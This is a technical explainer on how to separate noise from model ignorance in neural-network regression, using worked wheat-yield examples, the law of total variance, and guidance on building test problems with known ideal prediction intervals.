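# Separating noise from model ignorance in neural regression, and measuring how far prediction intervals are from ideal ones

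## Noise, ignorance and the intervals that express them

Regression predicts a number, such as the yield of a field or the remaining life of a machine part, from measured quantities. A standard regression model, such as a neural network, returns one number for each input and doesn't indicate how far off that number may be. Uncertainty quantification, a branch of statistics and machine learning, provides that information, usually as a range around the prediction. Predictions miss because outcomes vary even when the inputs stay the same, and because the model may have learned the relation between inputs and outcomes imperfectly. More data will often correct the imperfect learning but will not reduce the variation in outcomes, so it is useful to know how much of the range comes from each.

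Most work in the area starts from the equation

y = f(x) + ε

in which x is the input, y the outcome, f(x) the true mean of the outcomes at that input, and ε the noise, a random term with mean zero. Training a model on pairs of inputs and outcomes gives an estimate of f, written f̂. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, trace ε to two origins: the process may be random in itself, or the inputs may omit minor factors that also influence the outcome.

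For example, let x be the nitrogen fertilizer applied to a plot of winter wheat, in kilograms per hectare, and y the grain yield, in tonnes per hectare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, studied 892 yield curves from two long-running English experiments, where yield rose steeply over the first 144 kg and then levelled off. Let f be a curve of that shape. Two plots given the same dose will still differ in yield because of drainage, pests and many other factors, and ε is that scatter. A model that has seen few heavily fertilized plots may put the plateau too high or too low, which is an error in f̂.

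Prediction errors alone are not enough to tell noise from model ignorance. At one of the sites, Wang and colleagues predicted each of 53 seasons from the other 52. The standard deviation of the error rose from 0.60 t/ha with no nitrogen to 1.49 t/ha at 288 kg. Yields may vary more on heavily fertilized land, but some of the increase may also come from thin data. For 122 of the 402 curves at that site, the "observed" yield at 288 kg was itself an extrapolation, because those seasons had no plots above 192 kg.

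### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that would remain at a given input if the true relation between inputs and outcomes were known. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is uncertainty about that relation itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up only the meaning of the word. Total predictive uncertainty about a new outcome combines both kinds.

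The noise standard deviation, σ(x), measures aleatoric uncertainty. Noise is homoscedastic if σ(x) is the same at every input and heteroscedastic if it changes with the input. Morales and Sheppard (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling to Reduce Epistemic Uncertainty Using Prediction Interval-Generation Neural Networks*, simulated a wheat field with heteroscedastic noise that increases with rainfall and fertilizer rate. Their reason was that heavy doses can bring diminishing returns or nutrient imbalances, which are hard to predict.

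More data reduces ignorance but not noise. Suppose that σ is 1 t/ha at some fertilizer rate and that a researcher estimates f there by averaging independent plots. The estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5 t/ha with four plots and 0.1 t/ha with a hundred, but the next plot's yield will still vary around f with a standard deviation of 1 t/ha. If the plots are noisier, the researcher needs more of them to estimate f with the same precision.

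Ignorance has two sources. The training procedure chooses from a class of functions, such as all straight lines or all networks of a certain size, and may fail to find the best one in that class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this approximation uncertainty. The class may also not contain the true function, which they call model uncertainty. In the wheat example, a straight line fitted to ten plots has an uncertain slope. Ten thousand plots would determine the slope almost exactly, but the line would still keep rising where the real yield levels off. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish parameter uncertainty from model-form uncertainty in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*.

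The remedy is more data in one case and a better class of models in the other. Pearce and colleagues note that neural network researchers mostly set aside the problem of a wrong model class, on the grounds that a large network can approximate almost any function. Unlike fitting a straight line, training a network starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two networks can reach different estimates from identical data. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, count this randomness as part of epistemic uncertainty, alongside the effect of a limited sample.

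### Adding the two variances

The error of a prediction splits into two terms:

y − f̂(x) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + ε

The bracket is the error in the estimate of the mean, and ε is the noise in the new outcome. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. If the two terms are independent, the covariance is zero and

total variance = noise variance + epistemic variance.

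Independence is a reasonable assumption when the noise in the new outcome did not also affect the training data. It can fail when the two share a source of noise. For example, if the training plots and the new plot all grew in the same wet season, and the season lowered every yield, then the estimate f̂ and the new outcome are both too low. The two errors partly cancel, so the simple sum overstates the total.

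Outside an artificial test nobody can observe the bracket, because nobody knows f. The practical substitute is a collection of models that are all plausible given the data. Write θ for the parameters of one such model, μ_θ(x) for the mean it predicts and σ_θ²(x) for the noise variance it predicts. The law of total variance then gives

Var[y] = E[σ_θ²(x)] + Var[μ_θ(x)]

where E and the second Var are the average and the variance over the collection. In words, total variance is the average predicted noise variance plus the variance of the predicted means. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) includes a short proof for Gaussian outputs, but the result does not need the Gaussian shape. Under a single model the average of y² is σ_θ² + μ_θ². Averaging over models gives E[σ_θ²] + E[μ_θ²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, (E[μ_θ])², leaves the first term as it was and turns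 the other into the variance of μ_θ.

Methods differ in what they average over. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) average over a posterior, which is a probability distribution over network weights given the data. In practice, the true posterior of a network has to be approximated. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) instead take a plain average over a set of separately trained networks. Both methods still need the independence assumption in a slightly different form, namely that once θ is fixed, the training data carry no further information about the new outcome.

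Suppose four networks predict mean yields of 7.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 8.5 t/ha for the same plot, with noise variances of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The average noise variance is 1.0. Each mean is 0.5 from their average of 8.0, so the variance of the means is 0.25. Adding the two gives a total variance of 1.25.

Nemani and colleagues work the same split for Bayesian linear regression, where the algebra stays visible. For a straight line in the fertilizer rate N, with uncertain intercept and slope, their epistemic term becomes

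s₁² + s₂²N² + 2ρs₁s₂N

where s₁ and s₂ are the posterior standard deviations of the intercept and the slope, and ρ is the correlation between them. Take s₁ = 0.5, s₂ = 0.004 and ρ = −0.8. The epistemic standard deviation is then 0.5 t/ha at N = 0, falls to 0.3 at N = 100 and climbs to 0.85 at N = 300. Ignorance grows away from the region that pins the line down, even though the noise may be the same throughout. Nemani and colleagues add that the noise variance has nothing to do with this epistemic term. That is true of the formula once s₁ and s₂ are fixed, but noisier data would have left both of them larger, as in the calculation with averaged plots.

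The law is an identity about the models in the collection, so it holds even if the models are bad. If every model is a straight line, the models may agree closely on a wrong yield, and the variance of their means will then be small although their common error is large. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn, about the parallel split for classification, that the division is a modelling convention, since the choice of inputs and model class can move variability from one part to the other.

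### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range meant to contain the true mean f(x), so it expresses only ignorance. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a new outcome y with a stated probability, such as 95%, so it must also allow for noise. A farmer needs a confidence interval to estimate the average response to 200 kg of nitrogen, but a prediction interval to estimate what one particular plot may yield. Usage varies. Nemani and colleagues call a forecast that a bearing will last 120 ± 15 weeks a confidence interval, but by these definitions it is a prediction interval because it concerns when a single bearing will fail.

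Sluijterman and colleagues define a 95% confidence interval in terms of repeating the whole experiment. If a researcher collected new data, retrained the network and computed a new interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain f(x). Bayesian methods instead produce a credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, but researchers commonly judge it by how often it would contain f(x) in repeated experiments.

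The Gaussian formula for a 95% interval takes one step. If y has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then (y − μ)/s has the standard Gaussian distribution, which puts 2.5% of its probability above 1.96 and 2.5% below −1.96. So y falls within

μ ± 1.96 s

with probability 95%. With the epistemic standard deviation in place of s, the formula gives a confidence interval for f(x). With the total standard deviation it gives a prediction interval.

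In the example of the four networks, the noise standard deviation is 1 and the epistemic standard deviation is 0.5. Their variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) = √1.25 = 1.118, and the half-width of the prediction interval is 1.96 × 1.118 = 2.19. Someone who knew f would need a half-width of only 1.96. Adding the standard deviations directly would give 1.5 and a half-width of 2.94, about a third too wide.

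| Epistemic SD (noise SD = 1) | Total SD | Half-width, 95% confidence interval | Half-width, 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.96 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 2.236 | 3.92 | 4.38 |

The width of a prediction interval depends on the sum of the squared noise and epistemic standard deviations, so modest ignorance widens it only slightly. An epistemic standard deviation half as large as the noise widens it by 12%, and one a tenth as large widens it by 0.5%. The width of the confidence interval, by contrast, is proportional to the epistemic standard deviation.

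The formula assumes a Gaussian distribution, and the variance alone cannot show whether that assumption holds. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes more generally that the variance split summarizes uncertainty using only second moments. In one of Depeweg and colleagues' test problems, y is either 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x), with equal probability, plus noise of standard deviation 1. At x = 0 the outcomes cluster around 0 and around 10. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation about 5.1, so the Gaussian interval runs from −5 to 15, centred on a value that almost never occurs. A milder version of the problem arises whenever a method averages several Gaussians with different means, since the mixture is not Gaussian. A small collection of networks also gives an imprecise estimate of s, so Sluijterman and colleagues take the multiplier in their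 confidence intervals from Student's t distribution. With five networks, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96.

Neural-network researchers were already combining the two variances in the 1990s. In *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, Heskes trained 25 networks on resampled versions of 50 data points from a function with known noise, and compared the width of their 68% prediction intervals with the correct width. The intervals contained 65% of 1,000 test points, compared with 58% for a simpler method that ignored the error in the estimated mean. Heskes attributed most of that difference to a separate change, which was to estimate the noise from points held out of training because errors on the training points are too small. Allowing for ignorance mattered where data were scarce. Beyond the range of the training inputs, the fuller method's intervals kept widening, while the simpler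 method's stayed roughly constant.

Heskes could check the widths only because he chose the noise in the problem himself. A researcher who sets both f(x) and σ(x) can write down the ideal interval, f(x) ± 1.96σ(x) for Gaussian noise, at every input. Morales and Sheppard treat the distance between a model's interval and the ideal one as a measure of the model's ignorance.

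## When data can separate noise from ignorance

Outside artificial test problems, a researcher knows neither f(x) nor σ(x), and usually has only one outcome for each input. Suppose five wheat plots receive 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104 kg of nitrogen and yield 7.0, 8.6, 7.4, 8.9 and 7.6 t/ha. A jagged curve through all five points fits these yields with no noise, but a flat line at their average, 7.9, also fits them if the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8. A second plot at 103 kg would help distinguish the two explanations, since it should yield exactly 8.9 under the jagged curve and anything from about 6.3 to 9.5 under the flat line. Plots at new doses would not help, because a more jagged curve could pass through those points as well.

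Most people would choose the flat line because they don't expect one extra kilogram of fertilizer to change the yield by 1.6 t/ha. That expectation comes from knowledge about crops, not from the five yields.

### One outcome per input

Flexible neural networks face the same choice in training. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, studied models in which one network predicts the mean μ(x) and another determines the noise variance σ²(x). Training minimizes the average over the data of

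½ [(y − μ(x))² / σ²(x) + log σ²(x)]

which is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, without its constant. If the mean network passes exactly through a point, the first term is zero and the second falls without limit as σ(x) shrinks. A σ of 0.1 contributes −2.3 and a σ of 0.001 contributes −6.9. So the loss favours the jagged curve with no noise.

The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on large network weights that keeps the fitted functions simple. When Wong-Toi and colleagues penalized the mean network heavily, the mean was nearly constant and the model attributed the variation in the data to noise. With almost no penalty, the mean ran nearly through every point. The shift between these extremes was sharp, and results varied substantially between repeated runs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says to expect estimates of aleatoric uncertainty,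 or noise, to be stable under retraining, so the variation between runs is a warning sign. However, stable estimates would not show that the model had separated the noise correctly, since a strong enough penalty produces the same flat mean every time.

The jagged curve would predict held-out data poorly, but that would not show that the yields are noisy. The errors would be the same if the true function had jumps that the network had not learned.

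Lee and Barber (2021) made this limit precise in *Distribution-free inference for regression*. They considered confidence intervals for f(x) that reach their stated coverage for any distribution of the data, with outcomes between 0 and 1. If the inputs are continuous, so that no value ever recurs, and the outcomes are noisy, the average width of such an interval cannot shrink to zero, however large the sample. The interval must even contain a new outcome with the stated probability, as a prediction interval does. This is because noisy data look exactly like noiseless data from a sufficiently jagged function, for which the outcome equals the mean.

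The interval can shrink when inputs recur, because pairs of points that share an input provide direct evidence about noise. If the inputs take M equally likely values and the sample has n points, this becomes possible once M is well below n². With 1,000 points and a million possible inputs, the expected number of such pairs is about 0.5. With 10,000 possible inputs it is about 50, even though most of the inputs never occur in the sample.

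### Assumptions that do the splitting

Smoothness is the most common assumption. If f hardly changes between neighbouring inputs, then most of the difference between their outcomes is noise. With constant noise, half the average squared difference between neighbours estimates

σ² + (Δf)²/2

where Δf is the change in the mean from one input to the next. Suppose that yield rises by at most 0.02 t/ha per kilogram and that σ is 1. For plots 1 kg apart, the second term is at most 0.0002. For plots 50 kg apart it can reach 0.5, and the estimate of the noise variance is then 1.5 instead of 1. For the five plots above, the method gives a σ of about 1.0.

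The researcher has to know how smooth the function is. Lee and Barber cite earlier results showing that, with n data points and d inputs, the width of confidence intervals can shrink in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)) if the degree of smoothness β is known, but not if β is unknown. For a function with a known limit on its slope, β is 1. Halving the width then takes 8 times as much data with one input and 4,096 times as much with ten.

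A researcher can estimate the noise level by pooling data from all inputs if it is constant. Otherwise, the noise level σ(x) must change smoothly with x, because a single outcome is not enough to estimate the noise level at its input.

Knowing the noise family sometimes helps. Suppose that insect counts on similar plots follow Poisson distributions, in which the variance equals the mean. If the counts average 9 and have a variance of 13, the plots' true means must vary, with a variance of 4. The same inference isn't possible with yes-or-no outcomes. If half the plots are infected, the variance is 0.25 whether each plot had an even chance of infection or half were certain to be infected and the rest were certain not to be. Consistent with this, Lee and Barber found that their limit is no weaker for binary outcomes. Assuming Gaussian noise with unknown variance isn't enough either, since the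 loss that Wong-Toi and colleagues studied already makes that assumption.

Some limit on extreme outcomes is necessary too. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) notes that with no assumptions on the distribution, even the overall mean of y has no informative confidence interval. An outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to shift the mean by any amount.

Where there are no data, conclusions about the mean and the noise depend entirely on assumptions. With the same limit on the slope, the mean yield 100 kg beyond the last plot could differ by 2 t/ha from the mean at that plot. The noise there could have any size unless the researcher assumes that it is constant or follows some known pattern. Confident extrapolation can still be reasonable when it rests on knowing the form of the relation. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), which presents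 a method for calibrating ensembles of classifiers, gives the example of a relation known to be linear.

### Repeating the measurement

Measuring the outcome several times at one input removes the need for smoothness, because f(x) is the same each time. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* names repeated measurement as one way to obtain a true value for the noise. The sample variance s² of k independent repeats estimates σ²(x). If the noise is Gaussian, (k − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose variance is 2(k − 1). The relative error of s² is therefore

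√(2/(k − 1))

or about 47% for ten repeats and 14% for a hundred. An error of 5% takes 801 repeats. The width of an interval depends on σ and not on σ², so its relative error is about half as large, at 24% for ten repeats and 7% for a hundred. Heavier tails make matters worse. For noise with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than a Gaussian, the error of the variance is 72% for ten repeats and 22% for a hundred.

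If the noise variance is the same at every input, a researcher can spread repeated measurements across many inputs. Two measurements at each of 50 inputs give an estimate of the variance with 50 degrees of freedom and a relative error of 20%. That error is not much worse than with 100 measurements at a single input, and the measurements also provide information about f at 50 inputs. If the variance changes with the input, the same calculation gives only its average.

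Repeats also have to vary in everything that the noise is meant to include. Ten plots with the same dose in the same season do not show the variation between seasons, and weighing one plot's grain ten times measures only the error of the scales. A simulator that uses fresh random numbers in each run avoids this problem and makes repeats easy to produce.

### Learning from pairs and sets of outcomes

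Models can also learn from a few outcomes for each of many inputs. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained classifiers on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second given the first. If its probabilities are already right, being given the first answer cannot improve its prediction of the second, so any improvement indicates ignorance.

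*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses an X-ray example to show why one label per input is not enough to separate noise from ignorance. A model predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed for each scan in a group. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half the scans clearly show that a cast is needed, half clearly show that it is not, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds. With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are positive in both cases. With two independent labels per scan, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations equally often, whereas clear scans produce only matching pairs.

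Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extended the method to regression. Let X range over the inputs to which a model gives the same prediction, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be two outcomes with independent noise at the same input. Each equals f(X) plus its own noise, and only f(X) is common to both, so

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var[f(X)]

which is the part of the predicted variance due to ignorance. Suppose that soil type is among the inputs but the network has not learned to use it. Plots on clay average 7 t/ha, plots on sand average 9, the soils are equally common, and the noise variance is 0.25. A single outcome has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Two outcomes from plots with the same soil have a covariance of 1, so a network trained on pairs can attribute 1 to ignorance and 0.25 to noise. If soil made no difference and the noise variance were 1.25, the covariance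 would be zero. Foglia and colleagues also proved that copying a single outcome to make a false pair fails, because the covariance then equals the total variance.

They tested both versions on 1,000 inputs between −6 and 6, with f(x) = x sin(x) and noise concentrated around x = 0. With genuine pairs, the covariance was large only outside the training range, and it did not change when they varied the noise from two-thirds to twice its original level. With copied outcomes, the covariance peaked at x = 0, where the noise was greatest.

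The guarantee for pairs requires a calibrated model, meaning one whose predicted distribution matches the actual distribution of outcomes averaged over all inputs that receive that prediction. For such a model, the covariance measures the error from treating different inputs alike. Most of Foglia and colleagues' evidence comes from outside the training distribution, where they offer no guarantee. In a wind-tunnel test, they trained on four air speeds from 7.3 to 14.1 m/s and tested at 4.7 m/s. The average absolute covariance rose from 0.0009 to 0.0117, but with a spread of 0.0098 over five runs. The pairs for each flow condition came from a single ten-second recording, so an error that stayed constant during a recording would have been counted as part of the true mean.

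The results are stronger for discrete outcomes. Ahdritz and colleagues use sets of k independent labels for each input and assume nothing about how the data arise. Once a model correctly predicts the distribution of these sets, its noise estimate approaches the true noise, averaged over inputs with the same prediction, at a rate of 1/√k. Pairs of labels are enough for a quadratic measure of uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues used a separate calibration set of pairs to obtain informative confidence intervals for the true probabilities of binary outcomes, even from a miscalibrated model. Lee and Barber's limit does not apply to this result because it concerns data with one outcome per sampled input.

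In many problems, each case has only one outcome. For example, a patient's illness runs its course only once, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. Where several labels exist, researchers often keep only the majority vote. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that this discards the information about disagreement.

### Noise depends on the recorded inputs

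If nobody had recorded soil type in the wheat example, the difference between clay and sand would count as noise. A simple model shows the size of such an effect. Let

y = x₁ + x₂ + e

where x₂ has a standard deviation of 1, e has a standard deviation of 0.5, and all three terms are independent and Gaussian. To someone who records only x₁, the noise variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The noise standard deviation is 1.118, and the ideal 95% interval has a half-width of 2.19. Once x₂ is recorded as well, the noise standard deviation is 0.5 and the half-width falls to 0.98. Nothing in the process has changed.

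Both intervals are ideal for the inputs they use, and both contain 95% of outcomes overall. But the wider one contains almost every outcome when x₂ is near 0 and only about 65% when x₂ is 2.

In general, as Gruber and colleagues show, the law of total variance applies with the unrecorded variables Z in place of a model's parameters:

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + Var(E[Y | x, Z])

with the average and the outer variance taken over Z at the given x. The first term is the average noise that would remain if Z were known. The second is the variation in the mean that Z causes, and it moves out of the noise when somebody records Z. Their extreme case is a die. A roll is pure chance to an observer with no measurements, but is predictable in principle from the die's initial position and motion.

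What counts as a repeat also depends on which inputs the researcher records. With only x₁ recorded, a proper repeat keeps x₁ fixed and draws a new x₂. If two outcomes share the same x₂ instead, their covariance is 1, and the pair method would count as ignorance what is only noise under the definition for x₁ alone.

### The dispute over definitions

Some researchers object to the two-part division itself. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. Their main target is a formula based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 when the outcome is certain and log 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. The formula treats the entropy of the overall prediction as total uncertainty, the average entropy with the model's parameters fixed as noise, and the difference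 as ignorance. It is the entropy counterpart of the variance split in the previous section.

Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish the "noise" term from three other quantities: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the uncertainty that the model would retain after unlimited data. For example, before any toss of a coin, a model that treats every probability of heads as equally likely has a total entropy of 0.69, which the formula splits into 0.50 of noise and 0.19 of ignorance. After unlimited tosses, all 0.69 will remain if the coin is fair, and none will remain if it always lands heads. The formula gives the same split in both cases because it depends only on the model's current beliefs.

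Uncertainty about parameters need not affect predictions. If y = (a + b)x, data can determine the sum a + b exactly but leave a and b individually unknown, and every prediction depends only on the sum.

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that two standard definitions of ignorance can contradict each other. One is mutual information, which measures how much knowing some hidden quantity would reduce the entropy of the outcome. The other is the uncertainty that disappears with more training data.

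The construction has two inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. At input 0 every outcome is a fair coin toss independent of J. At input 1 every outcome equals J. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the outcome at input 1. The training data contain no information about J, so the uncertainty stays at log 2 for any sample size. Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so all of it is mutual information and none is noise. But more training data would never reduce it, so by the second account it is not ignorance, even though a single observation at input 1 would remove it.

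The outcome at either input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25, which is all noise at input 0 and all ignorance at input 1.

The exact contradiction holds only when there is no training data at input 1, but Young shows that a small overlap changes little in practice. Suppose 10% of outcomes at input 1 differ from J. The mutual information is then 0.37 with no data from input 1. If one training point in a thousand comes from there, at least a quarter of that remains until the sample exceeds about 780 points.

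Young therefore divides ignorance into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data, whatever the source, but observes that reducibility then depends on which data one may collect. Researchers often validate an estimate of ignorance by checking that it shrinks as they collect more of the same kind of data. The estimate in this example would fail that check even though it is correct.

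### The definition behind an ideal interval

These arguments count against a universal split between noise and ignorance, but the two can still be separated relative to stated conditions. Bickford Smith and colleagues define such a split themselves. They fix a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering data, and call uncertainty reducible if unlimited data under that policy would be expected to remove it. With squared error as the loss, the measure of uncertainty is the variance. Heiss and colleagues keep the conventional terms but define them relative to further observations of the same kind, and accept that recording a new input can lower the noise. In their example, a model uses a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month, and becomes less uncertain once it also has the location.

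Gruber and colleagues define noise as Var(Y | x), the variance of outcomes at the recorded inputs, and ignorance as all remaining uncertainty. This definition of noise does not depend on a model or learning method, which matters when the model is wrong. For example, fitting a straight line to yields that level off leaves a misfit that the method cannot reduce. Under their definition, this misfit is ignorance because it is not part of Var(Y | x).

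An interval comparison uses the definition of Gruber and colleagues, in which the ideal interval depends only on the distribution of outcomes at the recorded inputs. In Young's construction, the ideal interval at input 1 is the single point J. If a model is trained only at input 0, any wider interval at input 1 counts as ignorance, even though more data at input 0 could never narrow it. The person who builds the test problem does not have to solve the identification problem, but the model under test usually still has one outcome per input, so separating noise from a jagged function depends on the model's assumptions.

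## Setting up a test problem with known noise

To build a test problem, a researcher chooses an input range, a true mean f(x), a noise standard deviation σ(x) and a family for the noise, such as the Gaussian. The researcher also decides where the training inputs fall, and often leaves part of the range with few or none, so that models have something to be ignorant about. A program then generates each training outcome as

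y = f(x) + σ(x)v

where v is a random number from the chosen family with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last step is to pick test inputs across the whole range and compute the ideal interval at each, which for Gaussian noise is f(x) ± 1.96σ(x). The model receives only the training pairs.

A problem from Depeweg and colleagues can serve as an example:

y = 7 sin(x) + 3|cos(x/2)|ε

where ε is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Here f(x) is 7 sin(x) and σ(x) is 3|cos(x/2)|.

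| x | True mean | Noise SD | Ideal lower bound | Ideal upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | −5.88 | 5.88 |
| 1 | 5.89 | 2.63 | 0.73 | 11.05 |
| 2 | 6.37 | 1.62 | 3.19 | 9.54 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −5.30 | 1.25 | −7.74 | −2.85 |

The noise vanishes at x = π, so the ideal interval there is a single point.

Morales and Sheppard reused this problem, calling it hetero, along with two other one-dimensional problems, cos and cosqr. The cos problem comes from *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation* (Morales and Sheppard, 2022).

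### Traps in printed definitions

Papers usually write Gaussian noise as N(0, s), but s is the standard deviation in some papers and the variance in others. Morales and Sheppard do not say which they mean. In cos, s equals 4 at x = 0. If that is the standard deviation, the ideal half-width is 1.96 × 4 = 7.84. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 2 and the half-width is 3.92.

Someone who generates the data under one reading and computes the interval under the other will get an "ideal" interval that contains 67% or 99.99% of outcomes. This mistake is easy to catch by drawing 10,000 outcomes at one input and counting how many fall inside the interval. But the count doesn't show which reading the original scores on cos are based on, so new scores are hard to compare with them.

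Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues state in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (2024) that their s is the standard deviation. In other papers the reader has to infer whether the noise parameter is a standard deviation or a variance. Pearce and colleagues use y = 0.3 sin(x) + 0.2ε, with ε drawn from N(0, x⁴) in one version and from an exponential distribution, written exp(1/x²), in another. If 1/x² is the rate of the exponential distribution, its standard deviation is x², so the two versions have the same noise level only if x⁴ is a variance, which is probably what they intended.

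For the hetero problem, Morales and Sheppard print the noise term as 3cos(x/2), omitting the absolute value in the original. This term turns negative once |x| exceeds π, so it cannot be a standard deviation or a variance there. The omission affects much of the data in the original version, where two of the three clusters of inputs are centred at −4 and 4.

The missing absolute value may not affect the distribution of the data. If a program multiplies a standard Gaussian number by −1.25, the result has the same distribution as if it had multiplied by 1.25. But the missing absolute value does swap the bounds of the ideal interval. At x = 4 the "lower" bound is −2.85 and the "upper" bound is −7.74, so a model that returned exactly the right interval would appear to be wrong by 4.89 at each end. In the original, 3|cos(x/2)| multiplies a standard Gaussian variable, so s is a standard deviation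 in this problem and the half-width at x = 0 is 5.88. If s were a variance, the half-width would be 3.39.

Misprints occur too. Morales and Sheppard divide the noise term for their simulated wheat field by 150 in the main text and by 1,500 in the appendix, which could change the width of the ideal interval by up to a factor of ten.

Noise with several terms needs the rule for adding variances. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, include the problem

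y = x sin(x) + 0.3xε₁ + 0.3ε₂

with two independent standard Gaussian terms. The noise standard deviation is 0.3√(x² + 1), not 0.3(x + 1), so the half-width at x = 1 is 0.83.

### Leaving regions short of data

For cos, Morales and Sheppard drew 200 training inputs uniformly and described no deliberate gap. Random draws still leave gaps, and with 200 draws the widest gap averages 2.9% of the range, about six times the average spacing. In cosqr, one region is sparse by design, although the paper gives conflicting counts of the points in it.

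Depeweg and colleagues drew 750 inputs from three equally weighted Gaussian clusters centred at −4, 0 and 4, which leaves little data between the clusters. They call the clusters' spreads of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4 variance parameters, but label them σ, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. About 5 of the 750 points should fall between x = 2 and x = 3 if these values are standard deviations, and about 18 if they are variances. The standard error of an average over those points would be about twice as large with 5 points as with 18, so the ambiguity affects how much uncertainty from limited data a good model should have there.

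The shape of f inside a gap matters as well as the gap's width. Pearce and colleagues trained an ensemble on 50 points between −4 and −1 and 50 between 1 and 4, with f(x) = 0.02x³ and a noise standard deviation of 0.06. The function is almost flat across the gap. A straight line between its values at the gap's two edges would miss the true mean by at most 0.008, about an eighth of the noise standard deviation.

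Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues made a much harder gap. Their function is f(x) = 0.5 + cos(4πx) for x between 0 and 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.05, and the training data omit inputs from 0.35 to 0.65. The true mean is 0.19 at both edges of the gap but rises to 1.5 in the middle, so a straight line across the gap would be off by 1.31 there, or 26 noise standard deviations.

A model that interpolates smoothly could therefore produce a near-ideal interval on the first problem by luck, without any information about the gap. Using several functions that agree where there are data and differ inside the gap would reduce the role of luck.

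The choice of test inputs determines how much a gap in the training data affects an average over them. In the hetero problem, the stretch between 2 and 3 contains 10% of the test inputs if they lie on a uniform grid from −5 to 5. If they followed the distribution of the training inputs, it would contain less than 1% under the first reading of the cluster spreads, and a model could fail there with little effect on the average. Depeweg and colleagues drew their 500 test inputs uniformly.

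### Ideal intervals for noise that is not Gaussian

The multiplier 1.96 is correct only for Gaussian noise. For other families, the researcher needs the quantiles of v, where the p-quantile q_p is the value that v falls below with probability p. The central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of outcomes on each side:

f(x) + σ(x)q₀.₀₂₅ to f(x) + σ(x)q₀.₉₇₅

If the shape of the noise changes with x as well as its spread, the quantiles have to be computed separately at each input.

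Exponential noise shows how much this matters. Let E be an exponential variable with mean 1, so that its standard deviation is also 1, and let v = E − 1. The probability that E exceeds t is e^(−t), so

q_p = −ln(1 − p) − 1

The central 95% interval runs from −ln(0.975) − 1 = −0.975 to −ln(0.025) − 1 = 2.689. The shortest interval that contains 95% of outcomes instead runs from −1 to −ln(0.05) − 1 = 1.996, because the density is highest at the smallest possible value, −1, and falls steadily from there.

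The Gaussian formula gives an interval of −1.96 to 1.96. If a researcher used that as the ideal, a model that returned the exact central interval would have an error of 0.985 at the lower bound and 0.729 at the upper bound, or 1.71 in total. That is slightly worse than the total error of 1.62 that a model would have under Gaussian noise if its interval were too wide because its epistemic standard deviation was as large as the noise standard deviation.

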